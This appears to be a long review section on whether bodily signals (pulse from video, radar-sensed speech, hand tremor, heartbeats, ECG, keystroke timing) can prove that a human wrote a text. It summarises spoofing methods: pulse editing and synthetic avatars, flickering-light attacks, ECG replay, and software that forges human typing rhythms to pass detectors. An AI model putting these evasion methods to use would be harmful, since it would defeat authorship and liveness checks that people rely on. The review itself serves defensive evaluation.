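A fake made without a driver video can't inherit a pulse from one. The clearest case is a talking-face video, which software makes from a single photograph and a soundtrack. Harraq and Aldwairi proposed using rPPG to detect these videos in *PulseGuard*. In their later paper, from November 2026, they write that *PulseGuard* had not established that the useful signal came from the heart, and they set out to test whether it did.

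The study used Celeb-DF++, a video collection that covers 22 forgery methods. No one in the test videos appeared in the training videos. The study used only the first 160 frames of every video, real or fake, so that differences in length could not help the detector. A small neural network then classified each video from its pulse trace alone.

On talking-face videos, the simple CHROM trace detected fakes with an AUC of 0.998, while RhythmFormer, a modern network built to extract pulses, reached only 0.869. If detection depended on the fakes lacking a heartbeat, RhythmFormer should have scored higher, because it is the better pulse estimator.

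The next tests varied where the trace came from and which parts of it the detector could use. The table gives the AUC for CHROM traces.

| Type of fake | Face | Background | Face, frames shuffled | Face, 0.7–4 Hz only | Face, 4–12 Hz only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking face, from a photograph and a soundtrack | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.521 | 0.943 | 0.992 |
| Reenactment, from a photograph and another person's movements | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.505 | 0.809 | 0.996 |
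| Face swap | 0.888 | 0.720 | 0.496 | 0.547 | 0.798 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.637 |

For the first two types, the wall behind the person worked as well as the face. Shuffling the frames reduced the AUC to about 0.5, so the signal lies in how colours change from one frame to the next. Frequencies above the heart-rate range were more informative than those within it. The signal remained when the team gave all the videos the same frame rate, resolution and encoding.

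Harraq and Aldwairi then altered the traces to see what would change the detector's classifications. A video at 25 frames per second can contain frequencies up to 12.5 Hz, at which a colour alternates from one frame to the next. When they removed everything above 8 Hz from the fakes, the detector classified 97% of them as real. When they added noise between 12 and 12.5 Hz to genuine traces, at the level found in fakes, it classified 99.8% of them as fake. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes raised the share classified as real only from 2.0% to 2.5%. When they removed the heart-rate frequencies from genuine traces, the detector classified 3.7% as fake, fewer than when they removed equally wide bands elsewhere.

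The detector was apparently responding to flicker. To find its source, the team regenerated 199 real videos with two animation tools. When a tool animated a face from the first frame of the original video, the detector distinguished the copy from the original with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.93, depending on the tool and settings. When one of the tools instead rebuilt each frame from that same frame, the AUC was 0.58, which is consistent with guessing. Harraq and Aldwairi suggest that the flicker arises because an animation tool draws every frame from one still image and has nothing to keep small colour errors consistent between frames. They present this as a hypothesis because testing it would require access to the generators' internals.

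Detectors trained on CHROM traces from Celeb-DF++ also labelled more than 99% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake. Yet one of them mislabelled only 1% of a set of real YouTube videos collected by the same process as the real videos in Celeb-DF++. The detectors had largely learned to recognise where a video came from. A detector based on CLIP, a general-purpose image network, mislabelled 86% to 88% of the same FaceForensics++ videos, so the problem is not limited to pulse traces.

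How researchers split their data can hide such weaknesses. One detector, which combined pulse traces with lip features, reached an AUC of 0.929 when real videos from the test set also appeared in the training set. When no one appeared in both sets, its AUC fell to 0.634.

The study has limits, most of which the paper states. It had no sensor readings for these videos, so it can show that the detectors do not rely mainly on a pulse, but not that every fake lacks one. The test set contained about 100 real videos of nine people, and the regeneration experiment had only 32 to 34 test clips of each kind. The flicker was much stronger in the talking-face fakes than in the regenerated videos, so some of it may come from how the generators encode their output. The study's classifiers resemble the published detectors but are not the same systems. The one published system that the researchers could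 run, DeepFakesON-Phys, reached an AUC of 0.575 on talking-face videos.

They recommend that anyone who proposes a detector based on a bodily signal should also report:

- how the same model performs on the background and on the whole frame
- how it performs after shuffling the frames
- separate results for frequencies inside and outside the heart-rate range
- results with real and fake videos sampled and encoded in the same way
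- how it scores real videos from other sources, and whether it can separate two sets of real videos
- results with no person appearing in both training and test data

The study by Yang and colleagues shows why these controls matter. Their detector combined features from a pulse-estimating network with measurements of expression, head position and gaze, and reached an AUC of 0.93 on face swaps and 0.97 on motion transfer. With the pulse features alone, it reached 0.89 and 0.95. Yang and colleagues kept the people separate and used sensor readings to confirm that the forgeries damaged the pulse. But they did not test the background or shuffle the frames, so it is unclear how much of the detector's success came from the damaged pulse rather than other traces of forgery.

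### How inherited pulses and flicker fit together

The two main studies tested different kinds of fakes, which explains why their results seem to conflict. Seibold and colleagues found a pulse in fakes made from driver videos, from which the fakes could inherit it. Harraq and Aldwairi used a pulse method to separate real videos almost perfectly from talking-face fakes, which had no driver videos. A face swap can also contain both a real person's pulse and flicker from the generator, in which case a pulse test would accept it and a flicker test might reject it.

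One result from Harraq and Aldwairi fits the idea of inheritance well. RhythmFormer, a dedicated pulse extractor, had an AUC of 0.509 on face swaps, barely better than chance. We would expect this if real and swapped faces both contained a driver's pulse, although without sensor readings, other explanations are possible.

For premise 1, this means that a pulse is weak evidence that a face is genuine, and that the high scores of earlier detectors do not show that they identified fakes by a missing pulse. The detectors may still be useful for detecting flicker, but flicker is a flaw that developers of generators can reduce. The makers of the original Celeb-DF forgeries did so deliberately, and the CHROM detector's AUC on those videos was only 0.604.

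The dependence on source would also be a problem for an issuer of certificates. Writers own many different laptops and webcams, and a detector trained on a few of them might reject honest people because of their equipment. An issuer could reduce the problem by supplying its own recording software and training the detector on a wide range of devices, but it would have to measure the false rejection rate on cameras not included in the training.

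Current video generators leave other traces, which appear across frames. In *VAE Rhythm*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that create whole videos, including OpenAI's Sora, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0. To save computation, most such generators compress several consecutive frames, usually four, into one unit and then expand it again, so image quality varies slightly with a frame's position in its group. A camera records each frame separately, so it leaves no such pattern.

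Sun and colleagues tested 39 versions of 31 generators. The pattern was significantly stronger than in real videos in 30 of the 36 versions that they could compare directly. Used as a detector without any training, the pattern gave an AUC of 0.90 for Sora and 0.87 for Kling 3.0, but only 0.58 for Google's Veo 3.1, which rose to 0.73 at a higher resolution. The pattern was weaker in two older generators than in real videos.

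This is probably not the flicker that Harraq and Aldwairi found, which was strongest between consecutive frames rather than over groups of four. Neither team measured whether current generators produce anything like a heartbeat. Both studies found that software can detect generated video from its timing without any reference to the body.

### Adding, changing and removing a pulse

An inherited pulse is an accidental result of face swapping, but other researchers have shown that software can also put a pulse into a video on purpose. Their aims were mostly benign, such as protecting medical privacy or producing training data.

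Zhou and colleagues built a system that takes a real video of a face and a written instruction such as "Heart rate 80 bpm", and changes the skin colours to match. It can also remove the pulse. The user needs the video file and a trained model, and the face looks almost the same afterwards. In one collection of videos, a standard estimator's readings were an average of 10 beats per minute from the target after editing, compared with 44 before. The edits misled all seven estimators that the team tested. When the team rebuilt an older method, PulseEdit, it missed a target of 120 beats per minute by 15 to 20.

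An error of 10 beats per minute would matter if a checker compared the video with a heart sensor on the writer's wrist, but much less if the checker only looked for a believable resting rate, since 70 and 80 are both believable. However, Zhou and colleagues measured estimated heart rates, and a video with the right rate could still fail a liveness test for other reasons.

*Intervention-Based Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) presents an editor with finer control, which can remove a pulse from real video or change its strength, timing and frequency. The editor is meant to help train better pulse estimators, so tools that improve pulse measurement can also help people forge pulses.

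The most complete example is *Heartian* (Fan, Echevarria and colleagues, 2026), which gives a synthetic head a pulse. It starts from software that builds a three-dimensional avatar of a particular person from video. The original avatar has no pulse because the skin's underlying colour stays constant. *Heartian* adds a layer that varies the green component of the skin in the shape of a real pulse wave. With the best combination of heart-rate estimator and test collection, the heart rate read from the finished video differed from the chosen rate by an average of 0.97 beats per minute.

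The result was less consistent in a second collection, where the best estimator was off by 4.74 beats per minute and the others by 10 to 17, partly because the avatars jittered slightly. The method also needs a video of the person with a matching sensor recording, and it prepares each avatar in advance, so as it stands it could not be used to respond to a live prompt. The hardware cost is modest, since the team used a consumer graphics card. In a small test on three people, the team also gave avatars other people's heart rates.

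*Heartian* removes what was left of the banknote analogy in *FakeCatcher*, because its developers know how the pulse signal works and can give their avatar a heart rate of their choice. Unlike a face swap, the avatar can have a pulse that doesn't match any real person's, which also matters for detection.

### Attacks with light

Because rPPG measures reflected light, a forger can fake a pulse without editing the video by shining a lamp that changes colour on the face. Speth and colleagues tested this with a small coloured light, controlled by an inexpensive hobbyist computer and placed close to the face but out of frame. They assumed that the attacker knew the internal settings of one pulse-estimating network, but not the victim's real heart rate.

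In tests on four living volunteers, the attack raised the network's average error from 0.06 to 26.9 beats per minute, but brought its estimate closer to the attacker's target than to the true rate only 30% of the time. Some of the targets were unrealistic, including one of 300 beats per minute. A second estimator, POS, was closer to the target 93% of the time. CHROM's average error was only 2.69, apparently because of the point at which it filters the signal. When the team removed the filter, the error rose to 86.

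The attack worked better on a 3D-printed mask, which has no pulse to interfere with the signal from the light. The network's estimate always stayed within 2 beats per minute of the target, and CHROM's did so 75% of the time. This undermines the oldest use of rPPG, telling masks from skin. The false pulse was still noticeably weaker than a living person's, though, and the team did not test the mask against a complete liveness product, which might have detected it by its texture or material.

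Speth and colleagues also changed the video data directly, which in a real system would be an injection attack. Changing each colour value by no more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 let them control the network's reading almost completely. As defences, they suggest training estimators on such attacks or combining several colour methods, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once. They also suggest a thermal camera, which would be harder to spoof because it measures heat from the skin instead of reflected light, but ordinary laptops do not have one.

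### Local blood flow as a defence

All the forgeries described so far either aim for a single rhythm across the whole face or reproduce one by accident. In a living face, blood reaches different parts at different times and in different amounts. Software can divide the face into small areas, measure the pulse in each, and map its strength and timing. A forged face might have the right heart rate but a map that no living face could produce.

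Seibold and colleagues trained a neural network on such maps from part of their own collection, and it separated genuine videos from face swaps with an AUC of 0.874. They call the result preliminary. It comes from one studio and no more than twelve people, and they report none of the controls that Harraq and Aldwairi later recommended. Because the network receives a map of the face, it could learn to recognise blending errors at the edge of the swapped area and never use the blood flow. FakeCatcher had also already compared three parts of the face with each other.

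Present forgeries might fail a good test of local blood flow. The *Heartian* avatar varies the pulse across the face, but Fan and colleagues trained it only to get the average right. The resulting pattern mostly follows how green the skin already is, rather than the layout of the blood vessels. They list training directly on the spatial pattern as a next step, which would partly correct this. Seibold and colleagues expect attackers to imitate blood-flow maps, and plan to add such forgeries to their training data.

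A map also needs better video than a single heart rate does. Averaging over the whole face makes the pulse visible above the noise, and each small area has fewer pixels to average. If an area contains a hundredth of the face's pixels and the noise is independent between pixels, the noise in its average will be ten times as large as in the whole-face average. The Berlin team filmed with an industrial camera at 2448 by 2048 pixels under even white light. A compressed webcam video of somebody typing in the evening would give a much poorer map, so a strict test would reject many honest writers.

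Fraunhofer HHI recommends checking local blood flow and also using cryptographic markers that show where a recording came from and whether anybody has altered it. Such markers would reveal an edited pulse without any analysis of skin. But they rely on a trustworthy camera (premise 2) and would not detect a mask under a pulsing light.

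## Heart, voice and movement sensors

A camera infers a pulse from changes in skin colour. Radar, motion sensors and electrodes measure the body's movements or electrical activity more directly. Several researchers and companies propose recording these signals while a person speaks or works. Such sensors may be harder to fool than a webcam, which would support premise 1. Whether the recording is also evidence about the work (premise 3) depends on how the signal and the work are connected.

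The connection between the bodily signal and the work is closest in speech. Vibrating vocal folds produce much of the sound, so saying a different word would have changed the vibration. A writer's heart doesn't produce the text, as Case 4 illustrated. It may beat faster during a difficult paragraph, but the same heartbeat could accompany countless other paragraphs.

### Matching a voice to a throat

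OriginStory, a radar and microphone system that began at Arizona State University, won a US Federal Trade Commission challenge on voice cloning, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers develop special microphone to verify human speech* (2024). The microphone records the voice while the radar measures tiny movements of the speaker's body, and software checks that both signals come from the same source. These movements include vocal-fold vibration, mouth motion, heartbeat and breathing, according to Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*. If the signals match, the device marks the audio as "authentically human" as it is recorded. The heartbeat can show only that somebody is alive, so the system has to use throat and mouth movements to link the speaker to particular words.

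The researchers behind the system set out the physics of that link. Lenz, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Speech Production Model for Radar*, start from the movement of the vocal folds, x(t), which reaches the two sensors by different routes:

- neck movement, which the radar measures: d(t) = k · x(t − τ)
- pulses of air from the vocal folds: e(t) = K · dx/dt
- speech, which the microphone records: s(t) = e(t) after the throat, mouth and nose have filtered it

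Here k and K are constants, and τ is the short time the vibration takes to cross the neck. Software estimates the filter from the speech, reverses it to recover e(t), and integrates e(t) to recover x(t). The result should resemble the neck movement. For example, if the vocal folds open and close 120 times a second, both signals should repeat 120 times a second.

Lenz and colleagues tested this on 66 people in a sound booth, who sat 25 centimetres from the radar, held an "ah" for about five seconds and read eight sentences. Speech processed this way resembled the radar signal significantly more than raw speech did. That supports the model, but the team tested no forgeries and did not measure how often a false match would pass. They also excluded anyone with a diagnosed respiratory or speech disorder. The model covers only voiced sounds such as vowels, because the vocal folds do not vibrate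 in sounds like "s" and "t".

The strongest claims come from OriginStory's challenge entry, *Authenticating the human origin of voice at the time of recording*, which gives an error rate below 0.004% and describes the body's signals as "near impossible to spoof". But it does not give the number of recordings, the kind of error or the result of any attack. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.004% would take about 75,000 independent recordings with no errors. Arizona State University describes a dataset of about 100 people and a prototype that performed well "in controlled settings".

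Visar Berisha, the professor who leads the research, is also chief executive and co-founder of the company OriginStory. In a spring 2026 article for the radio-industry magazine RedTech, he and a co-author from the image-authentication company Truepic wrote that OriginStory was still developing its hardware.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), a separate team, tested the same idea in more detail in *VoxAnchor*. They recorded 21 people reading four standard passages in front of a radar and a microphone. A neural network compared the two recordings in segments of 300 milliseconds, about the length of a word. The team reported an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) of 1.7% when the forgeries were random pairings of one recording's sound with another's throat movements.

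The radar system accepted fewer than 5% of recordings replayed through a loudspeaker and almost no synthetic speech. A loudspeaker's diaphragm reproduces the whole sound, including high frequencies that the flesh of the throat would damp, so its radar signal differs from that of a throat. Edited speech was harder to detect. When the team replaced single words with others from the same speaker, the equal error rate was 4.7%, compared with 33% for the best detector that used sound alone.

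These results depend on a cooperative speaker. The table gives equal error rates for detecting altered words, where 50% would be guessing.

| Condition | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 cm from the radar | Under 5% |
| 100 cm from the radar | Over 30% |
| Radar 45° to one side | 21% |
| Radar 60° to one side | 41% |
| Slight head turns | 4% |
| Vigorous arm gestures | 23% |
| Loud background noise | 17% |

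Someone who paces while dictating would unintentionally defeat the system. Hardware is another obstacle. OriginStory's entry describes its sensors as already present in many devices, but Han and colleagues write that consumer devices do not yet support this kind of speech sensing.

Both systems also depend on premise 2. Han and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert false audio but cannot tamper with the radar or its data. They also exclude an attack that replaces both recordings with another matched pair. The assumption is reasonable when a bank owns the equipment, but much less reasonable when the author owns it.

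Researchers should also test live voice conversion, in which software gives a person's speech somebody else's voice while keeping the words and timing. The speaker's throat movements would be genuine, like the pulse that a face swap carries over from its driver video. Han and colleagues mention live mimicry of a replayed recording as a stronger attack, but did not try it.

### A live voice reading a machine-written script

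Even a device that works perfectly gives no evidence that the speaker thought of the words. If a radio presenter reads out a script that a model wrote, the presenter's throat movements match the sound, and the device marks the recording as authentically human. The mark is correct, because a living person did speak every word.

This is enough for some works. A singer's performance or a witness's spoken statement consists largely of the sound, and a listener may mainly want to know that the voice is not a clone. But the audience for a political speech or a radio essay may also care who composed it. Berisha sometimes blurs the difference between speaking words and composing them. He says in the university's interview that the technology would "bind every word to the body that produced it", which fairly describes a working system. He also hopes that it will help restore confidence in "human-authored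 media", which would require evidence that a person composed the words. The RedTech article suggests that radio networks could use the system to enforce "human-only" content policies. The system would keep out synthetic presenters, but the network could still broadcast synthetic scripts read by people.

The same limit applies to the novelist's dictation in Case 2. But if the paralysed writer in Case 3 can speak, a voice check could help by showing that a living person spoke the words on the page.

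### Small movements of the hand

A-Live, from the California company Aerendir Mobile, tests whether the movement of a phone or wearable device is human, using the accelerometer and gyroscope that nearly every phone contains. The muscles of a hand holding a phone are never completely still, and Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026) argue in *A-Live* that these small movements have an irregular pattern that is difficult for machines to reproduce. The software calculates about 50 measures of rhythm and irregularity from one second of motion data, and about 100 small decision trees use these measures to classify the movement.

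All three authors work for Aerendir, and they keep the exact measures secret, although they offer a public demonstration. They ran the test 1,000 times on each of 101 phone and tablet models in commercial device farms, where scripts operate real phones remotely. The software wrongly detected human hands in nine of 61,000 trials on Android and in none of 40,000 on Apple devices. It wrongly rejected real users in 21 of 5,500 trials (0.4%). The paper does not state how many people took part, so the 5,500 trials could have come from a small group with similar hands.

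The low false acceptance rate is less impressive than the number of trials suggests, because phones in a device farm presumably sit in racks, and it is fairly easy to tell a phone in a rack from one in a hand. In the harder test, several electric motors shook a mounted phone in different combinations. A-Live rejected every attempt, but the paper does not report how many there were. The vibrations were engineered, and the paper reports no attempt to replay a real hand's recorded movements with a more precise machine.

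A simpler way to get around the test is to hold the phone while an agent writes the essay on a laptop. A-Live will correctly detect a human hand, though the team did not test this situation. An honest writer may fail the test if the phone is lying on the desk beside the laptop, because it has no hand movements to measure. Gharib and colleagues acknowledge that laptops and desktop computers may lack the necessary sensors, and suggest using a phone to verify the user of another device.

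Motion data could in principle be linked more closely to the text, because each tap on a phone shakes it slightly and software could check whether the shakes coincide with the letters. A-Live does not make this comparison. The company's later system, described in *A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026), signs a file after a successful check, and the signature is valid only for that file. But the system's stated non-goals include showing that a human created the content, or even that the user reviewed it. The prototype allows ten requests a minute, so one person could tag hundreds of model-written files in an hour.

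### Heartbeats as a "proof of humanity"

Radar can also pick up the movement of the chest with each heartbeat. In *Differentiating Conscious Human Entities From Autonomous AI Agents*, Halbe (2026) proposes using radar this way to certify office work. The signal is heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between successive beats. A heart beating 75 times a minute averages 800 milliseconds between beats, but three successive intervals might be 800, 840 and 810 milliseconds. These changes partly follow the person's breathing.

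In Halbe's design, a radar in the monitor or desk lamp measures the intervals between heartbeats throughout the working day. Software checks that the intervals lengthen and shorten with the breath and have the irregularity of a living heart. Occasionally the system plays a short tone, which should make the next few intervals slightly longer. Every minute it issues a signed "Proof-of-Humanity" token.

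Halbe is an independent researcher, and the paper is an April 2026 preprint that reports no original experiment. Its accuracy figures come from another team's medical study, in which radar measured the intervals between heartbeats in seated people with an average error of about 25 milliseconds. That study did not test forgeries. Halbe also claims that software can tell real intervals from generated ones with more than 97% accuracy, citing a description of heart-rate analysis software and a 1996 paper on statistical tests for nonlinearity, neither of which is a study of spoofing.

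A forger could replay a recording of a real heart, with all its natural irregularity, instead of generating the intervals, so the main defence against replay would be the response to the tone. Halbe did not measure how often genuine workers show that response, or whether the radar could detect it given its error of 25 milliseconds per beat. Engineers have also deceived two human-detection algorithms by injecting false human targets, with imitated vital-sign movements, into a radar. Han and colleagues consider throat vibration much harder to forge than a heartbeat, because a heartbeat is periodic while a throat vibration has to match each speech sound.

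Halbe concedes the more basic problem that a person sitting at a desk while an AI works is physically indistinguishable from a person working. The paper lists this as Case 4 and rates the remaining risk as high. It suggests asking occasional questions to check that the worker is paying attention, and running AI detection on the finished work. Yet the token also contains an "involvement" percentage, which is the share of the session in which the radar detected somebody. Someone who watched an agent write for three hours would score 100%, while time spent composing a chapter in one's head on a walk would not count.

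### Permission for an AI agent

*LICET* (Pereira, 2026) proposes a protocol with a different purpose. Before an AI agent transfers money or changes a drug dose, the protocol would check that the human approving the action is the right person, alive, and not under coercion or the influence of drugs. Pereira, the sole author, is at a Brazilian company and published the current text in July 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that sometimes leads to an internet standard. The draft, which expires on 3 January 2027, describes a reference implementation but reports no trial on people.

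The protocol has three layers, and the user has to wear a sensor for at least 60 seconds:

- An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, has to resemble the user's stored ECG closely enough.
- Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, has to show that a living person is wearing the sensor.
- Five signals, including heart-rate variability, skin temperature and tremor, have to lie near the user's own calm baseline.

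The third layer measures distance from the baseline in standard deviations, adjusted for signals that tend to change together, and the draft recommends refusing anyone more than 2.5 away. That limit looks too strict. If the five signals follow a normal distribution around the baseline, about 28% of sessions with a perfectly calm user would exceed it. The minimum baseline of five sessions is also too small. If each session supplies one set of averages, the adjustment for five signals needs at least six sessions.

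The first layer assumes that the shape of a person's ECG stays the same between sessions. *A Key to Your Heart* (Samarin and Sannella, 2019) tested this on 55 people with a consumer heart monitor. The error rate was 2.4% within one session but 9.7% between sessions four months apart, so the shape is only fairly stable.

Attackers have also copied heart signals. *Heartbeats in the Wild* (2020) reports that Eberz and colleagues fooled ECG identity checks with a 62% success rate. Their attack required a recording of the victim's heart from another device, which software then converted to look like the target device's readings. The equipment was cheap, and an ordinary audio player could deliver the signal, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021). For identity checks that use a pulse instead of an ECG, *Hiding Your Signals* (2022) describes an attack that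 needs only a video of the victim's face, from which software reconstructs the pulse wave.

All of these attackers had to imitate a particular victim, but an attacker trying to obtain an anonymous certificate would not have to. The defence would have to come from the sensor, and Pereira acknowledges that this defence is weak. The draft grades evidence from wearable devices on four levels and forbids treating the lower two as proof of genuine measurement. Consumer devices that report through a phone's health app are on the second-lowest level. No consumer product yet reaches the highest level, at which secure hardware would authenticate the sensor reading itself.

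Even a flawless version of LICET would not certify authorship. If a calm, living person used it to authorise an agent to write and publish an essay, every check would rightly pass and the record would show the person's permission, even though the agent wrote the essay.

### Brain activity during writing

None of these proposals measures brain activity, although composing takes place in the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a researcher could use it to compare people who write unaided with people who write with a language model. But a difference between the groups would not show which group a particular writer belonged to.

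Suppose the groups' average scores on some EEG measure differ by half a standard deviation. A study with enough volunteers would reliably detect the difference, but a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 40% of the individuals in each group, if the scores are normally distributed. Even with a difference of two standard deviations, it would misclassify about 16%.

The cause of such a difference would also be uncertain. People who use a model spend more of their time reading and less typing, and EEG responds to both activities. A measure that actually detected reading would flag a novelist rereading her own draft. To certify one person's essay, a test would have to distinguish composing from reading, copying and revising in people whose data were not used to develop it, with a known error rate for individuals.

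## Typing rhythm and who typed the text

Typing is more closely connected to a written text than a heartbeat is, because every key press adds or removes text. It is also easy to record, requiring only an ordinary keyboard and a small script on a web page (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*). How much the record proves depends on premise 1, because software might imitate human typing, and on premise 4, because a person might type somebody else's words.

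### Intervals and their variation

A keystroke log records when each key goes down and comes up. People who compose have to plan, search for words and reread, so researchers expect them to pause longer between keystrokes, type in shorter bursts and make more corrections than people who copy. *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019) gave early support to this idea by showing that bursts and writing speed were enough to separate free writing from two transcription tasks.

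The coefficient of variation measures how uneven the intervals are by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. Suppose a writer's intervals are 100, 120, 110, 130 and 540 milliseconds, and the last includes a pause to choose a word. The mean is 200 and the standard deviation is about 170, so the coefficient is 0.85 (170 ÷ 200). A simple program that presses keys at intervals of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 milliseconds has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, so its coefficient is 0.14.

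The coefficient doesn't depend on overall speed, since somebody who takes twice as long over every key gets the same value. But it ignores the order of the intervals, so a pause before a new sentence counts the same as a pause in the middle of a word, although the first is more likely to reflect planning. Detectors that analyze particular keys or the location of pauses use more of the information in the log.

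### Experiments with composed and copied text

In *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024) had 40 students answer four questions unaided and then do the same with internet access and tools such as ChatGPT. They also used two older collections of typing data in which retyping stood in for help from a model. In the first, from Stony Brook University, people wrote reviews and short essays and later retyped their own text. In the second, from the University at Buffalo, people answered questions freely and also copied out parts of a speech by Steve Jobs.

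Their detector was adapted from TypeNet, a neural network that other researchers had developed to recognise individuals by their typing. It was right 82% of the time when its training data included other samples from the same writers. For writers absent from that data, accuracy fell to between 64% and 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Mehta and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later added 90 people who first answered two questions unaided and then paraphrased a model's answers. They also tried LightGBM and CatBoost, two programs that combine many small decision trees. The table gives two error rates for each test, one for genuine writing and one for assisted writing, but doesn't label which is which because the later paper defines its false rejection rate in two opposite ways.

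| Detector | Errors on known writers | Errors on new writers |
|---|---|---|
| TypeNet, Kundu and colleagues | 24% and 26% | 39–43% and 40% |
| TypeNet, Mehta and colleagues | 32% and 23% | 41% and 44% |
| LightGBM, Mehta and colleagues | 5% and 0% | 3% and 2% |
| CatBoost, Mehta and colleagues | 3% and 1% | 3% and 2% |

The tree-based detectors had low error rates on new writers, but they did not rely on timing alone. Both also used the number of backspaces, spelling mistakes and nouns per sentence, the average word length, and other properties of the text. And most of the writers in the combined data came from the two older collections, which contain no text generated by a model.

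Everybody in the Buffalo collection copied the same Steve Jobs speech, so a detector that counts nouns and measures words could partly learn to recognise that speech. When the team trained and tested LightGBM on that collection alone, its error rates were 1% and 3%. The rates were 10% and 13% on the Stony Brook collection, where people retyped their own words and the text therefore contained few clues. They were 4% and 12% for the students who had transcribed ChatGPT's answers, and 16% and 26% for those who had paraphrased them.

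The detectors also transferred badly to new data. When Mehta and colleagues trained LightGBM on the two older collections and tested it on people who had used ChatGPT, it misclassified 95% of one kind of writing and 1% of the other, which means it put nearly everything in the same class. Because the definitions conflict, it isn't clear whether it would have missed almost every assisted text or wrongly flagged almost every honest student.

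The paper also compares typing with the finished text. In several tests, detectors that use only the text do little better than chance. But the paper used DetectGPT, a method from 2023, and the open model Llama 3.3. The text detectors that Desai and colleagues tested in 2026 are much stronger, at least on unaltered model text.

The best evidence that people type with a different rhythm when they copy comes from a Korean study, *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025). In it, 69 university students answered six questions unaided, paraphrased ChatGPT's answers to six more and transcribed its answers to another six, typing 100 to 120 words for each. The researchers then trained detectors on the students' keystrokes. One set of features covered only timing, meaning how long students held each key and how long they took between particular pairs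 of keys. The researchers always tested the detectors on students who were not in the training data, and in the main test they judged a student's six answers from the same task together.

With these timing features, three classifiers recognised 99% to 100% of the transcribed sets, 76% to 87% of the paraphrased sets and 86% to 95% of the genuine ones. Eighteen fluent Korean speakers who saw only the finished answers recognised 49% of the transcribed texts and 42% of the paraphrased ones.

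The result depended on the type of question, though. Some questions asked students to remember or explain something, while others asked them to analyse, evaluate or create. When Roh and colleagues trained the detector on one type and tested it on the other, accuracy with the timing features fell below 72%. With features based on pauses, bursts and deletions, it was 81% to 87%. An examiner who changes the questions every year would therefore have to check that the detector still works.

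These experiments contradict Condrey's claim, in a January 2026 study of timing detectors, that no earlier system of this kind took account of people copying out model text by hand. All three teams tested some form of copying, and two tested both transcription and paraphrase of ChatGPT's answers. Condrey's own evidence on copy typing comes from the students that Kundu and colleagues recorded. The study is more convincing on software that imitates human timing.

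### Software that imitates human typing

Condrey began with an easy test, comparing 13,000 human typing sessions with 5,000 simulated ones in which a program pressed keys 30 to 80 milliseconds apart. The average coefficient of variation was 0.99 for the human sessions and 0.15 for the simulated ones. A threshold of 0.27 separated the two groups perfectly, since that was the highest value in any simulated session and every human session was at 0.44 or above.

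The next test was of timing forgery, in which software presses keys at human-looking intervals. The simplest of three versions drew its intervals from a collection of human ones, the second matched human averages and adjusted for pairs of letters, and the third used a small neural network trained on human sessions. All three are injection attacks, because they require the forger to control the computer that records the typing. The forger also needs public typing data, but no knowledge of the detector. Training the network took about 30 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

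Every forged session passed the threshold. Condrey's five classifiers also accepted at least 99.8% of the forgeries. They used seven timing measures, including the coefficient, average speed and the frequency of long pauses.

A stricter threshold stops more forgeries but also refuses more people. The table shows what happens as the required coefficient rises.

| Minimum coefficient | Neural network passes | Matched averages pass | Drawn intervals pass | Genuine sessions refused |
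|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 83% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 86% | 44% | 98% | 1.3% |
| 0.70 | 74% | 8% | 52% | 5.9% |
| 0.80 | 59% | 0% | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 32.6% |
| 1.00 | 31% | 0% | 0% | 52.7% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the test rejects about one in six genuine sessions and still accepts 59% of the neural network's forgeries. The share of genuine sessions it rejects would probably differ on other data, because the average coefficient in 11 other public collections ranged from 0.52, for people typing a fixed password, to 1.14, for free text.

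This is strong evidence against any detector that relies on the coefficient alone, but weaker evidence against timing detectors in general, because Condrey trained the five classifiers only to tell people from the crude program. Their training data included no careful forgeries, and they classified anything unlike the crude program as human. The forgeries differed from human typing in other ways. For example, the frequency of long pauses in the neural network's sessions differed from that in human sessions by nearly two standard deviations. Successive intervals in human typing also resemble each other slightly, while those in the two simpler forgeries were unrelated. Condrey replies that a forger could correct such traces, but reports no test of a detector trained on forgeries.

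Mehta and colleagues did run that kind of test, forging key presses for a new text from the timing habits of either the same writer or the whole group. Two tree-based detectors, LightGBM and CatBoost, accepted 93% to 97% of these forgeries as genuine, while TypeNet accepted none. After the team added forgeries to the training data, LightGBM and CatBoost accepted none either. But the same program made the forgeries for both training and testing, and the team leaves more adaptive forgeries for later work. Together, the two studies suggest that a detector can be trained to catch a particular kind of forgery, but that a new kind has a good chance of being accepted as genuine.

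The Condrey study attributes the use of the coefficient of variation as a detector to Kundu and colleagues, but their paper never mentions it. The study also did not run TypeNet or any other published system. It describes its main human data as 13,000 Stony Brook sessions by 1,060 people, but Kundu and colleagues list 196 people in the Stony Brook collection and Mehta and colleagues describe 2,600 texts, so the source of the rest is unclear. The study gives the crude program a coefficient of 0.15, but intervals spread evenly between 30 and 80 milliseconds should give about 0.26. None of this changes the basic finding, because 0.26 is still well below that of any human session and Mehta and colleagues independently fooled two detectors of their own.

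Forging a particular person's typing is harder. In Condrey's survey of earlier attacks on typing-based identity checks, most success rates were between 20% and 60%. An identity check could therefore help a university notice that a hired ghostwriter had typed an essay in a student's place, a use for typing data that Kundu and colleagues mention. It would not help if the ghostwriter emailed the essay to the student, who then typed it out.

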